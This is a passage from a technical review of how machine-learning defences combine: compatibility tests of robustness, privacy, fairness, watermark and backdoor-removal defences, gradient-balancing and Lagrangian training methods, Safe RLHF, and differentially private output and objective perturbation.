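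For a fairer test they chose eleven defences and ran new combinations on Fashion-MNIST and on UTKFace, where the network judges whether a person is under 30. They first measured each defence alone. Some of these baselines are:

| Defence | Measure | Fashion-MNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean accuracy | 91.0% | 80.3% |
| TRADES | Clean accuracy | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 8.0% → 76.6% | 0.0% → 37.4% |
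| DP-SGD | Clean accuracy | 86.8% | 74.1% |
| | Privacy budget | 1.36 | 2.89 |
| Fairness penalty | Clean accuracy | no groups | 76.9% |
| | Equalised odds gap | no groups | 28.1 → 10.9 points |
| Pruning | Clean accuracy | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| | Backdoor success | 99.95% → 66.4% | 99.98% → 8.6% |

Pruning here means deleting the parts of a trained network that respond to an attacker's planted trigger. Duddu and colleagues measured accuracy under attack by running several versions of AutoAttack and reporting the result for the most damaging one, which is a much sounder test than a single PGD run.

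On UTKFace, TRADES reached 37.4% accuracy under attack on a task with two possible answers. A classifier that always gave the more common answer would score at least 50%, so a pair of defences that only matches TRADES's accuracy under attack is not usefully robust.

Each defence in the 30 new pairs kept the settings it had when used alone. A pair counted as a conflict if either defence did worse than its own baseline on at least one of the two datasets. By this test, 22 pairs were compatible and eight conflicted. Def\Con classified 27 pairs correctly, with a balanced accuracy of 81%. The simpler rule classified 16 correctly according to the detailed counts, although the text gives 18.

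Always answering "compatible" would have been right for 22 of the 30 pairs, so Def\Con's results on the eight conflicts are more informative. It caught five, all through the same mechanism, in which a mark that works as a backdoor is followed by a defence designed to remove backdoors. Many of the compatible pairs were also easy, since in 19 of the 30 pairs at least one defence leaves the model unchanged. These defences explain the model's decisions, fingerprint it, or watermark it by falsifying a few of its answers. Def\Con is useful as a checklist for this kind of conflict, but it has shown little ability to find others.

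It missed three conflicts. A fairness penalty made dataset inference fail, with a p-value of 0.68, possibly because the penalty moves the decision boundary that dataset inference relies on. Two watermarks, one in the data and one in the model's answers, conflicted on UTKFace. Pruning an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.4% to zero on UTKFace, while clean accuracy on UTKFace rose to 80.3%, the same as with no defence. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters that memorise backdoors overlap with those that resist attacks.

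A few of the successes look odd. When the fairness penalty followed either kind of data watermark, the equalised odds gap was exactly zero in all five runs, at 79% accuracy. The penalty alone left a gap of 10.9 points. Two groups in a test set of more than 10,000 people would hardly ever have exactly equal error rates, so the zero gaps probably reflect a fault in the measurement.

### Retuning the conflicting pairs

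Duddu and colleagues then asked whether better settings could resolve the eight conflicts, using a grid search for each pair.

| Conflicting pair | Settings varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty, fingerprint | Penalty coefficient, fingerprint iterations and number | No setting worked |
| TRADES, pruning | Penalty coefficient, pruning threshold | No setting worked |
| Data watermark, watermark in answers | Trigger size, share of data and answers marked | Resolved |
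| Data watermark, pruning | Trigger size, share of data marked, pruning threshold | Resolved on Fashion-MNIST only |
| Data watermark, fine-tuning on clean data | Trigger size, share of data marked | No setting worked |
| Model watermark in the data, fine-tuning on clean data | Trigger size, share of data marked | No setting worked |
| Model watermark in the data, pruning | Trigger size, share of data marked, pruning threshold | No setting worked |
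| Model watermark in the loss, pruning | Share of data marked, training noise and step size, pruning threshold | No setting worked |

Retuning thus resolved one of the eight conflicts, which raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy to 86%, and partly resolved another. Even the one full success is doubtful. On UTKFace, the watermark in the answers was 62.3% accurate before retuning and 70.2% accurate with the best of 18 settings. Used alone, the watermark had reached 78.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs, so the researchers counted 70.2% as equivalent. With that much variation, at least one of the 18 settings was quite likely to pass by chance.

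Only the first two rows involve the coefficient of a penalty. The fairness coefficient took values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the TRADES coefficient 2, 4, 6 and 8. No value in either range made the other defence effective. This fits the claim that tuning recovers little, but in both pairs the second defence acts on the finished model, so the coefficient can influence it only indirectly. Duddu and colleagues say that their grids may have missed a setting that works, and that a failed search does not prove two defences incompatible. But for the pairs in which one defence is designed to remove the backdoor that the other plants, it is hard to see what setting could help.

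### An independent check

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs defences in every permitted combination and order, and uses it to test eleven defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. The paper confirms that backdoor watermarks conflict with adversarial training, and that adversarial training conflicts with later backdoor removal, the pair that Def\Con got wrong.

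The three studies disagree about fingerprints. Szyller and Asokan found that dataset inference works alongside both DP-SGD and adversarial training, and Def\Con predicts the same, but Sharma and colleagues report conflicts with both. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues flag any measure that worsens by more than 2%, whereas Szyller and Asokan only require the p-value to stay below 0.001, so a fingerprint could lose a good deal of confidence and still pass their test. For privacy, Sharma and colleagues measure the success of a membership-inference attack, while the other two studies use the privacy budget.

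The stage at which a defence acts also changed the outcome. Removing outliers from the data before adversarial training improved both defences, but removing backdoors after adversarial training caused a conflict. Within a single stage, results were better when outlier removal came before watermarking, plausibly because a filter that runs second can delete the watermark as an outlier.

Some of the larger combinations cast doubt on the precision of these results. Sharma and colleagues report that adding a fingerprint or an explanation to a set of five other defences raised accuracy under attack by more than 5%. Fingerprints and explanations only read the finished model and should not affect its robustness, so the increase is more likely to be variation between runs. Sharma and colleagues leave tuning the defences' settings to future work.

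### Three defences, and the pairs nobody ran

Def\Con extends to larger sets of defences by checking every pair. Duddu and colleagues tried this on six sets of three, though they mention five in the text, and concluded that three defences can work together. Aalto University describes this as a first in the literature.

When adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the answers were combined on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 79.4% and watermark accuracy was 100%, each at least as good as with the relevant defence alone. But the explanations' error rose from 0.12 to 0.96. On UTKFace, combining a fairness penalty, pruning and explanations gave an equalised odds gap of 8.1 points, and a planted backdoor worked 0.1% of the time. Two of the combinations have identical Fashion-MNIST results, although one uses fine-tuning against backdoors and the other uses pruning, and those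 two defences performed very differently alone, so one row is presumably a copying error.

These verdicts do not account for clean accuracy. The combination of the fairness penalty, pruning and explanations counts as effective even though the network's accuracy was 69.4%, against 80.3% without a defence. Duddu and colleagues say that compatible defences together rarely reduce accuracy more than the more damaging one does alone. But when pruning alone lowers accuracy by 15 points, a developer may not want the combination, however compatible the defences are. Duddu and colleagues leave predicting accuracy to future work because even a single defence's effect on it is poorly understood.

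None of the six sets includes DP-SGD, and none has more than one defence that acts during training. Five of the eleven defences act during training: adversarial training, DP-SGD, the fairness penalty, fine-tuning against backdoors and a watermark written into the loss. They form ten pairs, none of which is among the 30 that Duddu and colleagues tested. Def\Con labels all ten as conflicts, on the grounds that the second defence would overwrite the first. DP-SGD followed by pruning is also missing from the 30, apparently because of a counting error.

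That reasoning holds for defences applied one after the other, where a network trained first for robustness and then for fairness may forget the robustness, but not for a weighted sum, where every training step uses both terms. Duddu and colleagues left these pairs out because testing them would require modifying the defences or alternating between them every few epochs, and Def\Con is meant for defences that developers use as they are. But the ten pairs include the three most likely to share a single objective: robustness with fairness, robustness with privacy, and fairness with privacy. The evidence on those three still comes from methods designed for one pair at a time, such as the private fairness training by Lowy and colleagues.

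## Changing weights or gradients during training, and using constraints instead

A developer can adjust how the terms of an objective are combined during training instead of fixing their coefficients in advance. Some methods reset the coefficients at every step based on gradient sizes, and others alter gradients that oppose each other. Most of the evidence about both comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Another approach sets a limit for each penalty and raises that penalty's coefficient for as long as the model exceeds the limit.

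### Rebalancing by gradient size

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjust the coefficients so that all the terms improve at similar rates. Let $G_k$ be the length of term $k$'s gradient, including its coefficient, and $\bar{G}$ the average length over all terms. Let $r_k$ be the term's current loss as a share of its starting value, divided by the average of these shares. A term that has improved less than the others has an $r_k$ above 1 and should get a longer gradient. GradNorm therefore updates the coefficients by gradient descent on

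$$\sum_k \left|\,G_k - \bar{G}\,r_k^{\alpha}\right|$$

while holding the targets $\bar{G}\,r_k^{\alpha}$ fixed, and then rescales the coefficients to a constant sum. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly slow terms gain weight.

Suppose the task loss has fallen to 40% of its starting value and the penalty to 80%. These percentages average 60%, so $r$ is 0.67 for the task loss and 1.33 for the penalty. Both coefficients are 1, and the gradients have lengths 8 for the task loss and 2 for the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the target lengths are 3.33 and 6.67. A step of size 0.025 lowers the task coefficient by 0.2 and raises the penalty coefficient by 0.05. Rescaling them to sum to 2 gives 0.86 and 1.14. If nothing else changed, the coefficients would settle near 0.22 and 1.78.

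Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of rooms, training a network to predict depth, surface orientation and the position of key points such as corners. They trained 100 networks with random fixed coefficients for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 80,000, and none matched GradNorm at that point. They then averaged the coefficients over a GradNorm run and trained a new network with those averages as fixed coefficients. On the larger of two architectures, this worked about as well as GradNorm, with a depth error of 0.638 metres, compared with 0.629 for GradNorm and 0.658 for equal coefficients. On the smaller one, the fixed averages kept nearly all of GradNorm's improvement in surface orientation but almost none of it in depth, with an error of 0.695 metres, compared with 0.663 for GradNorm and 0.697 for equal coefficients.

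The rate of improvement is a poor guide for setting the weights of many defences. An untrained classifier gives everyone nearly the same probability, so a parity penalty starts close to zero and rises as the model learns to tell people apart. The TRADES penalty behaves similarly. Relative to its small starting value, such a penalty would seem to get hundreds of times worse, and GradNorm would shift nearly all the weight to it. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing an unreliable starting loss with a theoretical one, but a parity penalty has no obvious theoretical starting value, so the developer would have to tune another number.

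### Projecting gradients and finding a common descent direction

PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, changes the gradients only when they conflict. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ have a negative inner product, it removes from $g_i$ the part that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

PCGrad does the same to $g_j$, using the original $g_i$, and adds the results. In the earlier example with terms $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-2y)^2$, the gradients at $(1,0)$ are $(2,2)$ and $(2,-4)$. PCGrad turns them into $(2.4, 1.2)$ and $(3,-3)$, which add up to $(5.4,-1.8)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model moves to $(0.46, 0.18)$, where the terms are 0.41 and 0.01, compared with 0.64 and 0.04 for the plain sum. About half of the improvement comes from taking a longer step.

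Coefficients of 1.5 and 1.2 on the original gradients would have produced the same step. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad is in general equivalent to changing the coefficients from one step to the next. With more than two tasks, the changes are partly random because PCGrad compares the gradients in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this random order matters a good deal in practice, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

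Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expect harm when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss curves sharply, so that a step helps the dominant task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients indicate. They prove that under conditions like these, one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead computes a direction that lowers every term. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It takes the shortest vector of the form $a g_1 + (1-a) g_2$, with

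$$a = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. For the gradients above, $a = 24/36 = 2/3$ and the combined gradient is $(2, 0)$. Its inner product with each of the two gradients is 4, so a small step lowers both terms at the same rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, both fall from 1 to 0.64.

Neither PCGrad nor MGDA lets the developer choose the compromise between task loss and penalty. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad projects both to zero and MGDA finds a combination of length zero, so training stops. In the one-parameter model with task loss $(\theta-3)^2$ and penalty $\theta^2$, this happens everywhere between 0 and 3. A PCGrad run with a learning rate of 0.1 that starts at $\theta = 5$ stops after two steps at 2.76, with a penalty of 7.6. A run that starts at $-2$ stops at 0.24, with a penalty of 0.06. The outcome depends on the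 starting point, which is unrelated to how much protection the developer wants. Yu and colleagues point out that gradients from random batches are rarely exactly opposite, so real runs are unlikely to stop this way, but the developer still can't set the level of protection without bringing back coefficients.

MGDA can also stall when one of the terms is a fairness penalty. If a classifier gives everyone the same probability, the parity penalty and its gradient are both zero. The shortest combination of the gradients is then zero, so training stops at a useless model even if an accurate and equally fair one exists. Near that point, the penalty's tiny gradient dominates the combination and progress is very slow. Common implementations rescale the gradients first, which reduces the slowdown but leaves the direction undefined when a gradient is exactly zero.

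### Whether fixed weights do as well

Two studies from 2022 found that these methods add little. Kurin and colleagues compared them with giving every task a coefficient of 1 and taking standard precautions against overfitting. Xin and colleagues, whose translation experiments appear above, compared them with tuned coefficients.

Kurin and colleagues used three image benchmarks and a set of robot-control tasks. On CelebA, where one network predicts 40 attributes of a face, they tuned the strength of a penalty on large parameters for every method and added dropout. No method consistently beat equal weights on any benchmark. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch on CelebA because it needs a separate gradient for each of the 40 tasks. With 50 robot tasks, training with equal weights took about 15 hours, whereas PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week. PCGrad had a slightly higher average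 success rate there, but the difference was not significant. Yu and colleagues had reported a large advantage for PCGrad on these robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues attributed the poor results for equal weights in that work to a failure to rescale rewards so that no task dominates.

They suggest that the special methods work mainly by preventing overfitting. Without dropout or a parameter penalty, training with equal weights overfitted sooner on CelebA than the other methods did, but stopping early closed the gap. Another method, GradDrop, randomly deletes parts of the gradients whose signs disagree. A version that ignored the signs did almost as well, which weakens the case that the conflict itself was the problem.

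Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each translation trade-off curve, using nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates. Five adaptive methods, including GradNorm, PCGrad and MGDA, fell on the French–Chinese curve. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. With Romanian in place of Chinese, the adaptive methods stayed near equal weights and missed the better split of 30 to 70.

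Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. With fixed weights, the network with four times as many layers trained at roughly the same 5 steps per second and had a better trade-off curve.

Poorly tuned baselines probably explain many earlier claims. The table compares the average error on CelebA that five other papers report for the same methods with the average test error that Xin and colleagues found after tuning each method.

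| Method | Lowest reported | Highest reported | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.71% | 9.99% | 9.23% |
| PCGrad | 8.69% | 10.01% | 9.35% |
| MGDA | 8.25% | 10.82% | 9.53% |

Results for the same method vary far more between papers than results for the three methods differ in the last column. Some of the reported figures may be validation scores. Xin and colleagues found that their validation scores were 0.3 to 0.5 points better than their test scores, because they had used the validation images to choose when to stop training.

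The two studies disagree about whether the weights need tuning. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive on this dataset, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best compromises gave object labelling less than a fifth of the weight.

The result with tuned weights matters more for defences than the result with equal weights. Kurin and colleagues' unregularised networks brought the training loss of every CelebA task close to its minimum, so the tasks barely competed. Accuracy and demographic parity do compete when repayment rates differ between groups, and equal weights would then be an arbitrary choice. The translation tasks also competed, and fixed weights still covered the range of trade-offs between them.

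There are good replies to the case for fixed weights. Xin and colleagues concede that a grid search like theirs takes prohibitive computation, while one GradNorm run can suggest reasonable weights. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings where equal weights fail, and their CelebA comparison had only three runs per method. Neither of these 2022 studies tested a defence. Hu and colleagues showed that, in a tiny linear network, gradient-balancing methods found compromises that no weighted sum reached.

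More recent experiments still do not show that gradient conflict is the main obstacle. In Jiang and colleagues' 2026 study, removing the opposition between gradients hardly changed accuracy. Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training lost most of its apparent advantage under stronger attacks, and it was compared mainly with an equally weighted average, the kind of untuned baseline that Xin and colleagues warn about. ExGrad did better on CIFAR-100, but it does not rely on the angle between gradients.

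### Training separate learners and merging them

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid adding the clean and adversarial losses at all. They train two copies of the same network, one on ordinary images and one on altered images, each with its own learning rate and other settings. A third, "global" network $\theta_g$ follows a running average of their parameters:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{robust}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

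From epoch 75 of 120, both learners restart from the global network every five epochs. Without these restarts, their parameters could diverge so much that the average would perform poorly. The finished model is the global network, which is no larger than a normally trained one. The extra training time should be modest, since ordinary training takes less than a tenth as long as adversarial training.

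Wang and colleagues tested all the methods with AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, under attack | Wide network, clean | Wide network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.3% | 44.4% | 87.3% | 46.1% |
| Average of clean and adversarial losses | 87.3% | 40.1% | 89.3% | 44.8% |
| TRADES, coefficient 1 | 87.9% | 40.3% | 87.2% | 49.8% |
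| Generalist++ | 89.1% | 46.1% | 91.0% | 52.9% |

Generalist++ beat all three baselines on both measures, but its gains were smaller on harder data. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was only 0.1 points higher. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the gains were 1.5 and 0.9 points respectively.

These results are more convincing than those for Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training because they hold under AutoAttack, but they do not show that separate training beats a well-tuned weighted sum. The comparison includes TRADES at only one coefficient, a low one that favours clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues' method reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 49.3% under AutoAttack with the same architecture and attack limit, so it is more robust than the separately trained model but has lower clean accuracy.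 Some of the gain may come from averaging parameters over time, which Wang and colleagues say improves both accuracies by itself. A fair test would apply the same averaging to the weighted-sum baselines and vary their coefficients.

The developer still has to choose the mixing ratio $\gamma$, which Wang and colleagues change on a schedule during training. When they added a third learner, trained against a different kind of attack, they found that the mixing ratios directly controlled the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The method may therefore reach a better set of compromises, but the developer has to pick one by trial and error.

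### Raising a multiplier until the model meets the limit

Lagrangian training starts from the constraint level, the limit $\epsilon$ on a penalty $R$. Each step updates both the multiplier and the model:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (R(\theta) - \epsilon)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda \nabla R(\theta)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a coefficient that rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is below it. If the multiplier's step size $\eta_\lambda$ is zero, $\lambda$ keeps its initial value and the method is an ordinary weighted sum.

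In the earlier one-parameter model, with the penalty $\theta^2$ limited to 1, training starts at $\theta = 3$ with $\lambda = 0$ and both step sizes at 0.1. The penalty is 9, which is 8 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.8. The task loss has zero gradient at this point and the penalty has a gradient of 6, so $\theta$ moves to $3 - 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 6 = 2.52$. After the next step, $\lambda$ is 1.34 and $\theta$ is 1.94. As training continues, $\lambda$ approaches 2 and $\theta$ approaches 1, the multiplier and solution found earlier for this limit, without any search over coefficients.

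The multiplier update uses only the value of $R$, not its gradient. A developer can therefore use the actual gap in decisions to update the multiplier and a smooth stand-in to update the model, which brings what training optimises closer to what the developer cares about.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on their linear classifier, which had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They used the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed coefficients and then as step sizes for the multiplier. The table shows six of these values.

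| Value | Fixed coefficient: average probability | Fixed coefficient: accuracy | Step size: average probability | Step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

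None of the 20 fixed coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, whereas 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The five smallest step sizes, one of which was zero, failed because the multiplier had not grown enough by the end of training. The Lagrangian models were 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the model whose fixed coefficient brought it closest to the target.

That ten-point difference comes from overshooting to 75% and doesn't show a general advantage of multipliers. A finer grid might well have succeeded, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Judging from the results on either side, values from roughly 1.77 to 1.89 would have worked. Each value in the grid is about 2.15 times the last, so the grid had only about a one in ten chance of including a value in that range. Bisection between 1 and 2.15 would probably have found one within two or three more runs. The experiment therefore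 shows that Lagrangian training is much easier to set up, but not that it finds models which fixed coefficients cannot reach. The cosine-sine example does show this, although the plain multiplier update also failed there and only a damped version reached the solution.

Lagrangian training adds little computation. It took 5% longer than training with a fixed coefficient in the probability experiment and under 2% longer in the experiment that limited a network's density.

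Limits do not remove a real trade-off. Suppose a model with one parameter $w$ must keep both $w^2$ and $(w-3)^2$ at or below 1. The first limit requires $w \le 1$ and the second $w \ge 2$, so no model meets both, and at least one multiplier keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues regard such growth as a useful warning that a limit may be impossible to meet. Training with a fixed coefficient would have produced a compromise without revealing that the limits conflict.

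### Objections to constraints

A multiplier can oscillate. It keeps rising until the model meets the limit, and by then the multiplier may be too high. The model then overcorrects, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to this lag between the multiplier and the model's behaviour. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that training can be slow and sensitive to the ratio of the two step sizes.

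A common remedy bases the multiplier on the current violation as well as the accumulated one, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the model improves. Another adds a quadratic penalty for exceeding the limit. Ramirez and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. They acknowledge that such remedies add new settings, and that having to tune these settings for every new problem discourages developers from using constraints.

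Noisy measurements are a more serious problem for fairness. Suppose a batch holds 32 people from each group and the model approves half of each group on average, so the true gap in approval rates is zero. The gap measured in a batch has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and its absolute value averages about 10 points. With a limit of 5 points on the absolute gap, the multiplier would tend to keep rising even though the true gap is zero. The developer can avoid this bias by setting two limits, one on the gap in each direction, because the signed errors cancel out over many batches. A larger sample or a running average reduces the remaining random variation. Under differential privacy, each measurement on private records also uses some of the privacy budget.

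A model can also meet the limit on its training data and miss it on new data. Lagrangian training makes this more likely in one respect, because it usually stops right at the limit. If the model's true gap is exactly 5 points, about half of all new test samples will show a larger one. A developer can set a stricter limit during training or check the result on held-out data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties generalise no better. That is fair, although a penalty that happens to overshoot the limit leaves some margin. Their probability experiment avoids both difficulties, since it measures the constraint on all 400 training points at every step and reports no results on new data.

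Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences. If a regulator allows a gap of 5 points, a constraint set at that limit makes the model easy to check, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but can look like routine tuning. A developer who wants more robustness at a reasonable loss of accuracy has no natural threshold to use as a constraint, and a sweep of coefficients shows the available compromises better than an arbitrary limit would.

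### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of multipliers in language models concerns harmful responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the language model's average reward. A refusal can be safer than an answer but less helpful, so a single preference mixes two aims. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had people rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately and label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm.

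They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness data. The safety labels give the cost a meaningful zero: harmful responses should score above it and harmless ones below. Training then solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where the averages run over prompts and the model's responses, and a higher $d$ makes the limit stricter. The multiplier on the cost rises when the average response is too harmful and falls when the model has room to be more helpful.

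Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that provoked harmful responses. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The researchers also report a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than with a fixed weighting of reward and cost.

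The limit applies to the average cost, although Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every response. If 90% of responses have a cost of $-2$ and the other 10% are harmful, with a cost of $10$, the average is $-0.8$ and the model still passes with $d = 0$. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) draws the same distinction and counts a response as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

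Later work mostly tries to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another follow-up limits the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Such guarantees apply to the learned cost, so they do not cover harm that the cost model does not detect.

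*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses oscillation by modifying the update so that the final model provably converges, not just the average of the models over training. Its objective also combines the two approaches that Ramirez and colleagues contrast, using fixed weights for goals that are preferences and multipliers for those that are requirements.

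Other researchers have moved away from adjusting a multiplier while the language model trains. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a response.

A limit on the finished model also doesn't restrict its behaviour during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies methods that show people responses from slightly altered versions of the model to learn which changes help. Some of those versions could be harmful even if the final model is safe. The proposed algorithm keeps every version within the limits with high probability, but it has to use people's safety judgements to estimate how much margin remains.

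## Why tuned settings fail on other model families

Settings that suit a defence on one model family, such as logistic regressions, can fail on another, such as convolutional networks or transformers, for two reasons. Sometimes the defence relies on a mathematical property that the new family lacks, so no coefficient will make it work. In other cases the defence still runs, but the same coefficient has a different effect, so the developer has to tune it again.

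### Output perturbation needs a convex loss

In output perturbation, the developer trains a model as usual and then adds random noise to the finished parameters to make them differentially private. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that this works for logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the parameters:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

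The noise has to hide how far the best parameters can move when one record changes. If every input vector has length at most 1, that distance is at most $2/(n\lambda)$:

1. At the best parameters, the gradient of $J$ is zero.
2. Each record's loss has a gradient of length at most 1 and a weight of $1/n$, so replacing one record changes the gradient of $J$ by at most $2/n$.
3. The logistic loss is convex and the penalty curves upwards everywhere, so at a distance $t$ from its minimum, $J$ has a gradient of length at least $\lambda t$.
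4. At the new minimum, the old objective's gradient can be at most $2/n$. The distance $t$ between the two minima is therefore at most $2/(n\lambda)$.

With 10,000 records and a regularisation coefficient of 0.01, changing one record can move the best parameters by at most 0.02. The noise vector that hides this movement has an average length of $0.02\,d/\varepsilon$ for $d$ parameters, or 0.2 with ten parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$. The parameter vector can have a length of up to about 12, so the noise may do little harm.

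The coefficient therefore affects accuracy in two ways. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the noise by a factor of ten but pulls the parameters closer to zero, while lowering it to 0.001 makes the noise ten times larger. A coefficient tuned without privacy can easily be too low once the developer adds noise, even on the same model and data. Chaudhuri and colleagues also give a private way to choose the coefficient. Their method trains a model with each candidate value on a separate part of the data. With ten candidates, each model gets at most 1,000 of the 10,000 records, and the bound at a coefficient of 0.01 rises from 0.02 to at least 0.2.

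Steps 2 and 3 of the proof fail for a neural network. Step 2 fails because a record's gradient also depends on the weights in other layers, so it has no fixed limit. Step 3 fails because the loss is not convex. Suppose a model with one parameter $w$ has an average loss of $(w^2-1)^2$, apart from one record that contributes either $w/n$ or $-w/n$. With the same 10,000 records and coefficient of 0.01, the objective has minima near $-1$ and $1$, and which is lower depends on that one record. Changing the record moves the best $w$ by about 2, which is 100 times the bound, and collecting more records does not make this shift smaller. A coefficient above 4 would make the objective convex again, but its minimum would be almost exactly at zero, so the model would learn nothing.

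*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) removes the requirement that the loss be smooth, which extends output perturbation to support vector machines, but the loss must still be convex. DP-SGD does not require convexity because it limits each record's influence on every step, and its privacy guarantee does not depend on where the minimum lies.

### Adding noise to the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues found that it was generally more accurate to add noise to the objective before training than to the parameters afterwards. Their version adds a random linear term and again needs a convex loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanism*, proposed a version that works on any objective that is a polynomial in the parameters. It adds noise to each coefficient of the polynomial and then minimises the result. Squared-error regression already has this form. For logistic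 regression, they replaced part of the loss with a quadratic approximation. If $z$ is the model's score before it becomes a probability, the approximation is

$$\ln(1+e^z) \approx \ln 2 + \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

Zhang and colleagues calculate that this adds an average error of at most about 0.015, but their bound assumes that $z$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which corresponds to predicted probabilities between 27% and 73%. At $z = 5$, the approximation is off by 1.3. They also ruled out the method of Chaudhuri and colleagues for ordinary logistic regression because they mistakenly thought that the logistic loss is not convex.

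With $d$ features, the noise on each coefficient has scale

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{d^2}{4} + 3d\right)$$

which is 55 for ten features at $\varepsilon = 1$. The noise does not grow with the number of records, while the coefficients do, because they are sums over records. With 10,000 records, the coefficients of the ten squared parameters average at most 125. Noise of scale 55 would turn a coefficient of 125 negative about 5% of the time. The objective would then fall without limit in that direction and have no minimum, so Zhang and colleagues add a further step to repair such cases. With a million records, the same noise would be negligible.

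A fairness penalty can join the objective before the noise. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Classification via Calibrated Functional Mechanism*, built on a 2019 method by Xu, Yuan and Wu that did this for logistic regression. The penalty is the absolute value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar{a})\,x_i\cdot\theta$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of $a_i$. It is large when people in one group tend to get higher scores. Because the model is linear, the expression inside the absolute value is a simple sum over people once the group shares are known.

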